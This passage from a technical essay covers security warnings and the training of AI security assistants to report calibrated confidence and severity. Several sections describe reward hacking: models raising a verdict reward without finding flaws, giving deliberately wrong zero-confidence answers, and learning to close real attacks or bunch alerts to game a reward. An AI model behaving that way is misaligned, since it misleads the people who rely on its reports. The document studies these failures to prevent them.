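Most large-scale evidence on how people respond to security warnings comes from web browsers, and much of it is old. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past only 9–23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, nearly all of which were true. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. Many of these warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured sites.

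Firefox users clicked past only 33% of certificate warnings, which suggests that people don't always ignore warnings that are usually false. Part of the gap between Firefox and Chrome arises because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox (one warning out of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine out of ten).

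How quickly people click past warnings provides some evidence of habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition. About half the clicks past the most common type of certificate warning in Chrome came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, the rarest of the three main types. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue, but the comparison covers only three types, and an expired certificate may simply surprise people more. Brain scans also support habituation, because people's visual response to a warning drops sharply the second time they see it and partly recovers after a day without warnings.

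A warning to an ordinary user has to make its point in the part they see first. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so the extra explanation behind that link made almost no difference. People may also obey a warning without understanding it. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) notes that better designs had persuaded more people to heed warnings, but that earlier work suggested many still did not know what the warnings meant.

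Weinberger (2016) argues in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning the user has already dismissed as a false alarm makes the browser less trustworthy without making anyone safer. But if the browser remembered that decision forever, a single mistake would become permanent, so he and his colleagues tested six policies for how long to remember it. A security assistant can instead tie each dismissal to the reason for it, as Codex Security does.

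*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent Chrome setting, designed from the start to limit the number of warnings. It asks for permission before Chrome opens a public site without an encrypted connection. Warning about every unencrypted connection would interrupt roughly 1 in 50 page visits, so Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly, and it leaves out private addresses, such as those on an office network, where the risk is lower. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. These figures don't measure how many people heeded the warnings. Google scheduled the setting to become the default in October 2026.

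### What developers will put up with

Developers of code analysis tools set much stricter limits on false positives than the simple rule suggests. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. Google allowed none for checks that stop a program from building, and up to 10% for checks that comment during code review, when colleagues look over a proposed change. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a blogger's summary of an article about the analysis tool Coverity, says the tool's developers tried to keep false positives below 20%.

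These limits come from experience rather than experiments. Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to suit developers. They could click "Not useful" on any comment from a check, and Google switched off the check if too many people did.

The 10% limit should not apply to every security finding. Under the simple rule, reporting only findings that are at least 90% likely to be real implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. That might be reasonable for untidy code, but not for a flaw that could expose customer data. Facebook solved this problem by routing findings according to how certain they were. Its security analyser commented directly on a developer's change only for the kinds of flaw it detected most reliably. It sent less certain findings to a security engineer on call, or left them in a list for specialists.

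Where a warning appears can matter as much as whether it is right. Google first put its analyser's findings on a dashboard in 2006, and few engineers looked at it. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%. When Facebook assigned developers findings from a nightly scan by another tool, Infer, they fixed almost none. When Infer commented on changes during code review, while developers were already thinking about that code, they fixed more than 70%, although its false positive rate had not changed.

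An unclear message can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. One Google check flagged code that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only one of the usual formatting codes, but the message left this out. About once a week someone complained that the check was wrong, but it was correct every time. The complaints stopped after the team added the accepted code to the message.

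Current AI reviewers are well outside Google's old limit. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether developers on GitHub had acted on AI tools' suggestions. Developers acted on between two thirds and three quarters of the suggestions from the five most precise tools. Tools that commented more caught more problems, but developers ignored a larger share of their comments. The scores exclude code changes with no activity after the AI's review, which were more than half of the total. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it evaluates.

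In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied how developers responded to 54,713 review comments by three AI agents on Python projects. Developers resolved 73% of Copilot's comments, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Comments that included a ready-made fix succeeded more often (76% compared with 65%). Among comments about faulty behaviour, the longer ones did slightly worse. However, a statistical model that used these features to predict which comments would succeed did only slightly better than chance.

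The most common reason developers gave for leaving a comment unresolved was that they had written the code that way on purpose. As with the SOC alerts, the agent often lacked a fact about the project. Counting "resolved" comments also tends to overstate success, because the label mostly means that somebody closed the discussion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that someone can close a discussion without repairing the fault.

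### The same flaw, described badly and well

*Vibe Security Researchers* (Little CMS, 2026) describes a small experiment by the maintainer of Little CMS, an open-source library that manages colour in images. He added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" above some safe code. Within days, people began sending him reports of a "high importance vulnerability" there, with no steps to reproduce it.

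A report about the crafted file name could be just as inflated, even though the flaw is real. Suppose the assistant has run the sandbox test and a file has landed outside the upload folder. It might write:

> CRITICAL: Confirmed path traversal vulnerability allows full server takeover (CVSS 9.8)
>
> The vulnerability is in your archive upload feature. Attackers could overwrite arbitrary files, run malicious code and steal all customer data. It needs an immediate fix, and all file-handling code should be reviewed for similar issues.

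The test confirmed only that a file can be written outside the folder. The takeover claim and the score of 9.8 come from judging the flaw by its type and overlooking the login, the two shortcuts described earlier. The recommended review of all file-handling code might take weeks, but the platform team could answer the most important question in a few minutes.

A sound message on the same evidence fits in under 120 words:

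> **Uploaded archives can write files outside the upload folder.** In a test copy of version 4.2, I uploaded an archive with a crafted file name, and the service wrote a file outside the upload folder. This is likely a vulnerability (about 70%). I don't know who can upload archives to the live service. If customers can, I rate the flaw medium, because one customer could overwrite another's files. I'd rate it high if the service can also write to its own program folder, which I couldn't check. If only administrators can upload archives, this is probably just a bug. The next step is to ask the platform team who can upload archives, which can wait until tomorrow.

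The heading states only what the test showed. The reader can stop at the end and know what to do, which is important because maintainers already complain about the length of AI reports. Below the message, the assistant should put what the developer will need for the repair:

- the test archive and the commands, so that anyone can repeat the test
- the place in the code where the check is missing
- a proposed fix, which works out where each file would land and rejects it if that is outside the folder
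- the CVSS base score of 6.5 and the answers behind it, with "any customer can upload" marked as an assumption
- what the assistant has not checked, including the live settings and whether anyone has already used the flaw

### For an analyst and for an ordinary user

A SOC analyst can't repair the code and has little use for the proposed fix. The analyst needs to know what happened, when, on which account, and what they can do about it. Suppose the live service's logs later show a suspicious upload:

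> **Possible attack in progress (about 30% likely)**
>
> At 14:05 the customer account "mbrandt" uploaded an archive containing a file whose name starts with "../../". The live service then wrote a file outside the upload folder. Faulty backup software could also produce such a name. I found no scheduled security test. If this is an attack, other customers' files are at risk. I recommend suspending the account now, which you can undo at any time, and then asking the upload team to examine the file.

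The assistant should interrupt the analyst with this message, even though an attack is less likely than not. The message to the developer could wait, even at 70% confidence, because nobody seemed to be exploiting the flaw.

An ordinary user who receives a suspected phishing email needs a much shorter warning:

> This email is very likely fake (about 90%). It appears to come from your bank, but the link leads to a different website. Don't enter your password there. To check your account, open your bank's app.

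The best time to show a phishing warning is when the user clicks the link, and the warning should block the page until they choose what to do. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Egelman and colleagues in which 90% of people who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer still fell for the phishing attack. Among people whose warning interrupted them, 45% fell for it in Internet Explorer and none did in Firefox.

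Suggesting the bank's app also means a false alarm does little harm. If the email is genuine, the user loses a few seconds and still reaches the account. The assistant can therefore show this warning at a much lower probability of fraud than it would need to delete the email.

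## Training an assistant to judge and report well

A developer can write all these requirements into an assistant's instructions, but training often changes a model's behaviour more. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Models learn whatever raises the reward, including behaviour the developer never wanted.

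| Behaviour | Training data | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | Claims that a test or an owner has settled | Credit for being right, minus a penalty for misplaced confidence | Tested on general questions and maths |
| Sound severity | Flaws with the owner's final rating | A penalty that grows with the distance from that rating | Proposal |
| Few needless alerts | Weeks of alerts with known outcomes | Harm prevented, minus readers' time and lost attention | Proposal, though researchers have tested simpler rewards |
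| Admitting a missing fact | The same case with and without the deciding fact | A penalty for misplaced confidence, plus credit for naming the fact | Partly tested, on general questions |

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses can't score lower than one that admits uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence because developers optimise them to do well on such tests. A security assistant would learn the same habit if its developer counted only the real vulnerabilities it found, because an extra report could raise its score but never lower it.

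The remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and no answer earns 0, then answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This is the same rule as for alerts, with *L* as the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss, so a security assistant needs an *L* well below 1 but above zero.

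In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and gave no answer if the two differed. For xAI's Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 36%, so an ordinary leaderboard, which ranks by accuracy, would have placed the more careful version lower. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, double-checking raised the scores of all four models.

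Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### The Brier score as a penalty

Penalizing errors can teach a model when to report nothing, but an assistant also has to report its confidence. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the stated probability and the actual outcome. The rule is "proper" if a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true estimate.

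The Brier score, which served earlier as a measure of calibration, is a proper rule. Its cost is (*q* − outcome)², where *q* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 30% of the time. Saying 90% costs 0.01 when the claim is true and 0.81 when it is false, so the average cost is

0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

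Saying 30% costs 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. For any true probability *p*, the average cost is

*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p* × (1 − *p*).

The last term is the penalty from the remaining uncertainty, which no choice of *q* can reduce. The squared difference is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. In the example, saying 90% adds 0.36 to an unavoidable 0.21.

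Some natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between *q* and the outcome. When the true probability is 30%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. A model trained on that rule would learn to round its estimates to 0% or 100%.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this penalty with ordinary training for correct answers. Their reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This average rises with *p*, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating how likely it is.

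The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question properly required two particular paragraphs, and they had removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions.

| | Reward for correctness only | Reward with the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
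| Accuracy on six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, on maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Merely instructing the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the first set of questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

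The result on unfamiliar questions is more relevant to security work, because an assistant will encounter code and companies that its training did not cover. An error of 0.21 is less than half of 0.46 but still large.

The balance between the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty affects whether a model benefits from trying hard questions. With the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the developer keeps the reward for correctness but doubles the penalty, an honest model with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On those questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero.

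Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed both effects in a smaller Qwen model. The Brier penalty alone drove accuracy to nearly zero. When the penalty was doubled, accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones, and the model began to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. Accuracy collapsed completely on one set of maths problems but barely changed on another. A trial run on one dataset can therefore miss the flaw, so developers should check a reward's arithmetic before using it.

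Other researchers have changed the training procedure. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration, so they train the two separately. They report better calibration than ordinary training, and similar accuracy, on maths and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first uses supervised training to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values. This improved all five reinforcement learning methods tested with it. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a direct reading from the model. These methods have been tested mainly on general reasoning tasks, so how well they would work on security findings is still unknown.

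A company with a file of settled findings may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right answer to every training case is known, training the model directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning is suitable when people see only the outcome of the action the model took.

### Who chooses the claims

Damani and colleagues set the questions themselves, but a security assistant also decides what to report. Suppose the developer scores only the findings the assistant reports. Under the Brier penalty alone, reporting a finding with a 36% chance of being real loses 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23 points on average, while leaving it out loses nothing, so the assistant would learn to report only findings it is certain of. With the correctness reward added, reporting the same finding gains 0.36² = 0.13 points on average,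 and even a 1% guess gains something, so the assistant would learn to report everything.

The proposed remedy is for the developer to choose the cases and require the assistant to give a probability for each, including those it would not have reported. A separate step with its own threshold then determines whether to send an alert.

The claims also have to be specific. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. When they rewarded only the verdict, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", the models learned to raise their score without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. A model can get the verdict right and still give a wrong explanation. Training worked better when a second model judged whether the answer had identified the root cause, although the researchers warn that such judges differ from one another. Training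 on pairs of vulnerable and patched code also helped, because a model has to notice the small change that fixes the flaw in order to tell the two versions apart.

A model can also game a reward for citing evidence by citing far more code than is relevant. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) prevents this by scoring both the share of relevant code locations that the model cites and the share of its citations that are relevant.

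In the crafted file name example, a developer could reward each of the three claims separately. A test can show whether the check is missing and whether a file lands outside the folder, and the owner can decide whether that breaks the company's rules. If one label covered all three claims, an owner who declined a finding for policy reasons would also teach the assistant that it had misread the code.

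### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer who can't retrain a model can apply the statistical correction described earlier by fitting a curve that maps stated probabilities to actual rates. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every estimate by one fitted number. If that number is 2, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1), while 50% stays at 50%. This helps a model that is too extreme in both directions, but not one that overestimates everything. Isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never slopes downwards, can correct both problems but needs more data.

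Temperature scaling helps less when a model's raw scores are already well calibrated. In *ObliVul* (2026), a system for detecting vulnerabilities, the raw scores already roughly matched the share of vulnerable functions, so temperature scaling made mostly minor corrections.

Such corrections need past cases similar to the new ones, and *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that they can't restore information the score never contained. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a study of alert triage, describes an extreme case. All the example answers in the training data stated a confidence of 0.9, and every trained model then gave 0.9 for every alert. A correction could replace 0.9 with a more accurate average, but the analyst still wouldn't know which alerts to open. Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the example answers and calculating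 it from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

A correction can also use more information than the model's own estimate. In the "false trust" study discussed earlier, Siddiq and colleagues combined that estimate with counts of 16 risky patterns in the code, such as calls that run text as a program. They fitted the correction on 50 of their tasks and kept all the programs for a task on the same side of the split, because otherwise the correction could have learned the answers to particular tasks. A company should likewise keep duplicate findings together when it fits a correction.

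### Scoring severity by distance

The assistant could give a probability for each severity level, and the developer could score these probabilities against the owner's final rating. Calling a medium flaw critical is a bigger mistake than calling it high, but the ordinary Brier score treats the two as equally wrong. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes this point about ordered labels in general. The ranked probability score accounts for the distance between levels by applying the Brier score at each boundary, to the probability that the rating falls below that boundary.

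Suppose the assistant gives 10% to low, 60% to medium, 25% to high and 5% to critical. The probability of "low" is 10%, of "medium or lower" 70%, and of "high or lower" 95%. If the owner settles on medium, the first of these statements turns out false and the other two true, so the cost is

0.1² + (1 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.10.

An assistant that was certain of "high" would pay 1, and one that was certain of "critical" would pay 2.

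According to *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026), the ranked probability score is strictly proper, so an assistant that exaggerates should expect a worse score. If an assistant believes a flaw is 60% likely to be medium, 30% high and 10% critical, reporting those probabilities gives an average penalty of 0.33. Claiming certainty gives an average penalty of 0.5 for medium and 1.5 for critical. A company that cares most about the line between medium and high can give that boundary double weight without giving the assistant a reason to misstate its estimates.

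The closest tested methods reward a model for predicting single values. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) trains a model to fill in the metrics of a vulnerability assessment, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning that gives more reward for answers closer to the reference. *Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (2026) rewards predictions that fall within a set tolerance, on tasks outside security.

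An assistant trained on owners' ratings may learn to rate every flaw low. Suppose owners rated 90% of the flaws in the training data low, 7% medium and 3% high. An assistant that always says "certainly low" gets an average penalty of only 0.13, and one that always gives those three percentages gets 0.12. Neither has learned anything about individual flaws, and the serious ones are too rare to affect the average much.

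One remedy is to include many more serious flaws in training, along with pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the service can write to its own program folder. The assistant will then expect serious flaws too often, so the developer has to adjust its estimates. If half the training cases are high severity but only 3% of real ones are, the developer should multiply the assistant's odds of high severity by 3/97, which lowers an estimate of 90% to about 22%. This correction assumes that serious flaws in the training set resemble those in real use.

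### Rewarding a whole stream of alerts

Canale's study shows how a reasonable-looking reward can train an assistant to dismiss attacks. It used a simulated company network where the right verdict on every alert was known. The study trained a small open model on 1,208 alerts, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. Apart from some points for citing the right evidence, the reward was as follows.

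| Decision | If the alert is an attack | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it to a person | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it to a person scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%, but the examples in the previous section justified an interruption at 10% or even 1%. Lowering this reward's threshold to 1% would require a penalty of 98.5 points, instead of 1, for closing an attack.

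The most important test used 83 attack alerts of types left out of training. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of them. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of supervised training instead lowered it to 13%. When training had covered all the attack types, reinforcement learning cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, though only in a single run. Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive to close doubtful alerts but could not test this directly, because every model stated the same confidence.

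A fivefold increase in the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack gave mixed results, partly because of how the training method works. The method samples several answers to the same alert, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's spread. If a group contains only "close" and "send to a person", this division leaves the closures equally far below the average whether the penalty is 1 point or 5. A developer could skip the division, as Tan and colleagues did in their confidence experiments, but whether this would fix alert triage is untested.

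The reward proposed here covers a whole stream of alerts, for example a month's worth, because even a well-chosen reward for single alerts leaves out how each false alarm affects the reader's response to later ones. It adds up the harm prevented by alerts that the reader acts on and subtracts the time wasted on false alarms. Suppose ten real threats occur, acting on each prevents 50 hours of harm, and each false alarm wastes half an hour. An eager assistant catches all ten threats but raises 200 false alarms, while a selective one catches eight and raises 20. Assume also that each false alarm makes the reader 0.2 percentage points less likely to act on later alerts, and that the real threats are spread evenly among the false alarms.

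| | Hours saved, alerts scored singly | Hours saved, whole stream scored |
|---|---|---|
| Eager assistant | 400 | 300 |
| Selective assistant | 390 | 382 |

The order reverses because people reading the eager assistant's reports ignore a fifth of its true alerts. The 0.2-point figure is made up, so a developer would have to measure the real one or try a range of values.

An assistant could game this reward too. The reward gives the reader's attention no value after the last day of the stream, so the assistant might learn to send a burst of doubtful alerts just before the end. The developer can prevent this by rewarding the assistant for any reader attention left at the end, or by ending streams at random. If the reward includes a penalty for each message, the assistant might pack 50 unrelated findings into one, so the penalty should depend on reading time.

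Setting a limit on errors removes the need to guess how readers will react. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) treats triage as choosing which alerts to escalate under a cap on harmless ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest share of harmless escalations, at 0.000, compared with 0.007 and 0.041 for two anomaly detectors. A policy that never escalated anything would also score 0.000, so this measure needs to be paired with a count of the attacks caught.

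The opposite approach is to forbid missed threats and then close as many false alarms as possible. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used analysts' decisions from a large company's security operations center to train the written instructions that a language model follows, leaving the model unchanged. A second step revised these instructions after each mistake, and the system accepted a final version only if it missed no threat among 100 past alerts of the same kind. If no version passed, the alerts went to people.

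On later alerts, the agent using these instructions caught every threat in three of four categories and 81% in the fourth, where two methods that aimed for overall accuracy caught 58% and 49%. The limit also led the agent to pass along many harmless alerts, so its accuracy on one kind of password attack fell from 91% on the training alerts to 54% on later ones. For a system that closes alerts by itself, passing along harmless alerts is safer than closing real threats.

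"No missed threats" can mean little when there are few threats. The training set for the password attack contained only eight. An agent that misses one threat in four would still catch all eight about 10% of the time.

### Withholding the decisive fact

A developer can teach an assistant to admit what it doesn't know by taking a settled case and removing the fact that settled it. Damani and colleagues tested a form of this idea using questions with missing paragraphs, but it remains a proposal for security findings.

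The upload case could appear in three versions: the access rules let any customer upload archives, they let only administrators do so, or they are missing. The assistant should give a high probability of a vulnerability in the first version, a low one in the second, and something in between in the third, where it should also ask for the rules. The Brier penalty already encourages accurate probabilities. If 70% of the cases with missing rules turn out to be vulnerabilities, answering 70% gives the lowest average penalty.

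The assistant should also be rewarded for asking for the right fact. The developer can reveal the fact the assistant requested and measure how much its estimate improves. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a vulnerability at 70%, then lowers it to 5% after learning that only administrators may upload. If the finding is not a vulnerability, the squared error, or Brier score, falls from 0.49 to almost zero. An irrelevant fact would not improve the estimate.

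This credit for improvement has to carry less weight than the penalty on the first estimate. If the two have equal weight, the first estimate cancels out of the total, and the assistant loses nothing by starting with a wild guess. Giving the credit half the weight gives the assistant a reason to make both estimates honestly.

An assistant that trains mostly on cases with missing facts may learn to hedge even when it has all the facts. The training set should therefore include many complete cases, and training should penalize each question in proportion to the time the reader would need to answer it. Some cases should also put the missing fact in a file the assistant can open, so that looking it up earns a higher reward than asking.

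The triage agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) has to distinguish evidence of harmless activity from a search that returned nothing. An assistant can learn this difference from training cases that include both real attacks and harmless events with logs removed.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model with too little information should say "not enough information" with full confidence or attempt an answer with very low confidence. A security assistant can avoid the choice by giving a probability for the claim and naming the missing fact in a separate field.

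### Learning one owner's taste

Chen and colleagues used analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate as labels, and they describe these labels as a record of one company's priorities, not as universal truth. Such labels suit an assistant that will work only for that company. An assistant trained on the curl project's decisions and then used at a bank would still judge bugs by curl's priorities.

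Labels also become outdated, as curl's did when it tightened its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues give the example of a known sign of attack that analysts used to escalate but can safely dismiss once the company's outer defences block it. Their design therefore builds a new training set from only recent decisions each time it revises the instructions. But a recent period may contain no examples of a rare attack, so it would be safer to keep older examples of such attacks and have someone relabel them under the current rules.

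If an assistant is meant for many owners, each training case should include the owner's threat model and severity rules. The same flaw can then appear under two sets of rules with different right answers, which teaches the assistant to read the rules instead of memorising a verdict. A tool that learns from owners' corrections, as Codex Security does, also needs the reasons for them. Otherwise, it may treat a true finding as false because the owner closed it for convenience.

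The instructions that Chen and colleagues produced are about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, short enough for staff to read and correct. A company can't inspect a taste stored in a model's weights in the same way.

### Findings that nobody reviewed

An assistant usually gets labels only for the findings that it reported and someone checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a university learns how well a student does only if it admits the student (*Don't Throw it Away!*, 2022).

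Security systems that learn from analysts' past actions can reinforce analysts' mistakes. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an older system of this kind, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. If an analyst mistakenly closed an alert about a real attack, such a system learns that closing it was correct. Once the system closes alerts by itself, fewer people look at that kind of alert, so fewer mistakes are found. A developer should therefore never treat the assistant's own closures as evidence that the alerts were harmless.

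The basic remedy is to review a random sample of what the assistant dismissed. Suppose it dismisses 1,000 findings in a month and a person checks 50 of them at random. Each checked finding then represents 20. If two of the 50 are real, the best estimate is that the assistant wrongly dismissed 40. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140, because the estimate rests on only two cases. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that when the chance of checking a case is small, each checked case counts for so much that training becomes unstable.

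Checking a larger share of the doubtful findings makes better use of the reviewer's time. The reviewer could check a quarter of the findings the assistant put between 5% and the reporting threshold, and 2% of those it put lower. A real flaw in the first group would then count four times in training, and one in the second group 50 times. The low group still needs some checks because a confidently wrong assistant would put real flaws there.

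Chen and colleagues include sampled checks of automatically closed alerts in their design, and a single missed threat triggers a new round of training.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest another source of labels, which is to treat experts' decisions as the outcome for types of cases they have consistently decided the same way. This would save effort on scheduled scans and other familiar harmless events. It is riskier for anything subtle, because analysts can all miss the same thing or, as in the European SOC study, reach the right verdict without knowing why.

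## Testing an assistant before and after release

A high score in training is weak evidence of how an assistant will do on a company's own code and alerts, or of what people will do with its messages. The tests below begin with the cheapest, which uses past findings, then move to staged conversations, tests with readers, trials in a working SOC, and live use. An assistant that fails an early test should go back to its developer before anyone pays for a later test.

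### Findings with known outcomes

The developer collects findings that a test or an owner has settled, hides the outcomes, and asks the assistant for a probability and a severity for each. The set should include findings the assistant would not have reported, because otherwise the developer can't see which flaws the assistant misses. Where possible, the findings should also be newer than the model's training data, since the model may have read how an old public report turned out.

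Here is an invented result for 200 settled findings.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Average stated confidence | Real vulnerabilities | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 60 | 10% | 3 | 5% |
| 20–40% | 40 | 30% | 8 | 20% |
| 40–60% | 30 | 50% | 12 | 40% |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 20 | 50% |
| 80–100% | 30 | 90% | 21 | 70% |

A reliability diagram plots average stated confidence along the bottom and precision up the side, with one point for each confidence band. A perfectly calibrated assistant's points would lie on the diagonal. All five of this assistant's points lie below it, so the assistant is overconfident in every band. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and precision weighted by the number of findings in each band, is 0.12.

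Some of that error is due to chance. With so few findings in each band, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would typically have an error of about 0.05 on this test. This chance error is larger in smaller test sets, so a developer shouldn't compare calibration errors from sets of very different sizes.

The company can use the precision column to help choose a threshold. If it looked only at findings rated above 80%, it would find that 70% of them were real, but it would miss 43 of the 64 real vulnerabilities.

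Suppose the owners then rated the severity of those 64, again with invented numbers.

| Assistant's rating | Owner: high | Owner: medium | Owner: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Low | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The average signed error counts each level too high as +1 and each level too low as −1. The 22 flaws rated one level too high add 22, the four rated two levels too high add 8, and the four rated one level too low subtract 4. The total is 26, and dividing by 64 gives an average error of +0.41 levels.

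An assistant that rated half its flaws one level too high and the other half one level too low would have an average error of zero, so the developer should also report the size of the errors and break them down by label. In the earlier comparison of Claude's ratings with outside firms' ratings, the average error is only +0.08 levels, but it is +0.56 for the flaws that Claude called critical. It also helps to compare the assistant with a trivial baseline. The invented assistant agrees with the owners on 53% of flaws, and one that always answered "low" would agree on 44%.

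### Five confirmed out of 45

In November, curl's maintainers accepted five of 45 AI-reported vulnerabilities, or 11%. If those 45 are a random sample of what the scanner would report in similar code, the true rate could be quite different. For a share *p* of *n* findings, the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

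With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this comes to 0.142 ± 0.093, so the interval runs from about 5% to 24%.

If a new version of the scanner had nine of 45 findings accepted (20%), that would be weak evidence of improvement, because reliably telling a true acceptance rate of 11% from one of 20% takes about 260 findings from each version. The interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for the strictness of curl's rules. It is too narrow if several findings come from the same piece of code and tend to be accepted or rejected together.

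### What published benchmarks measure

The most relevant benchmark for severity uses full reports from a bug bounty site. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight language models 240 reports for which the supplier and the reporter had agreed on the CVSS answers. The best setup chose the right severity level for 49.6% of them, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

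One report described a path traversal flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The reporter added that an attacker could, for instance, plant a login key. In the agreed answers, the flaw had no impact on confidentiality because overwriting a file reveals nothing, but every model that gave a usable rating put that impact at "high". Feng and colleagues explain the upward errors partly by what each rating requires. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high rating, but a low rating needs some assurance that no such route exists, which reports rarely include.

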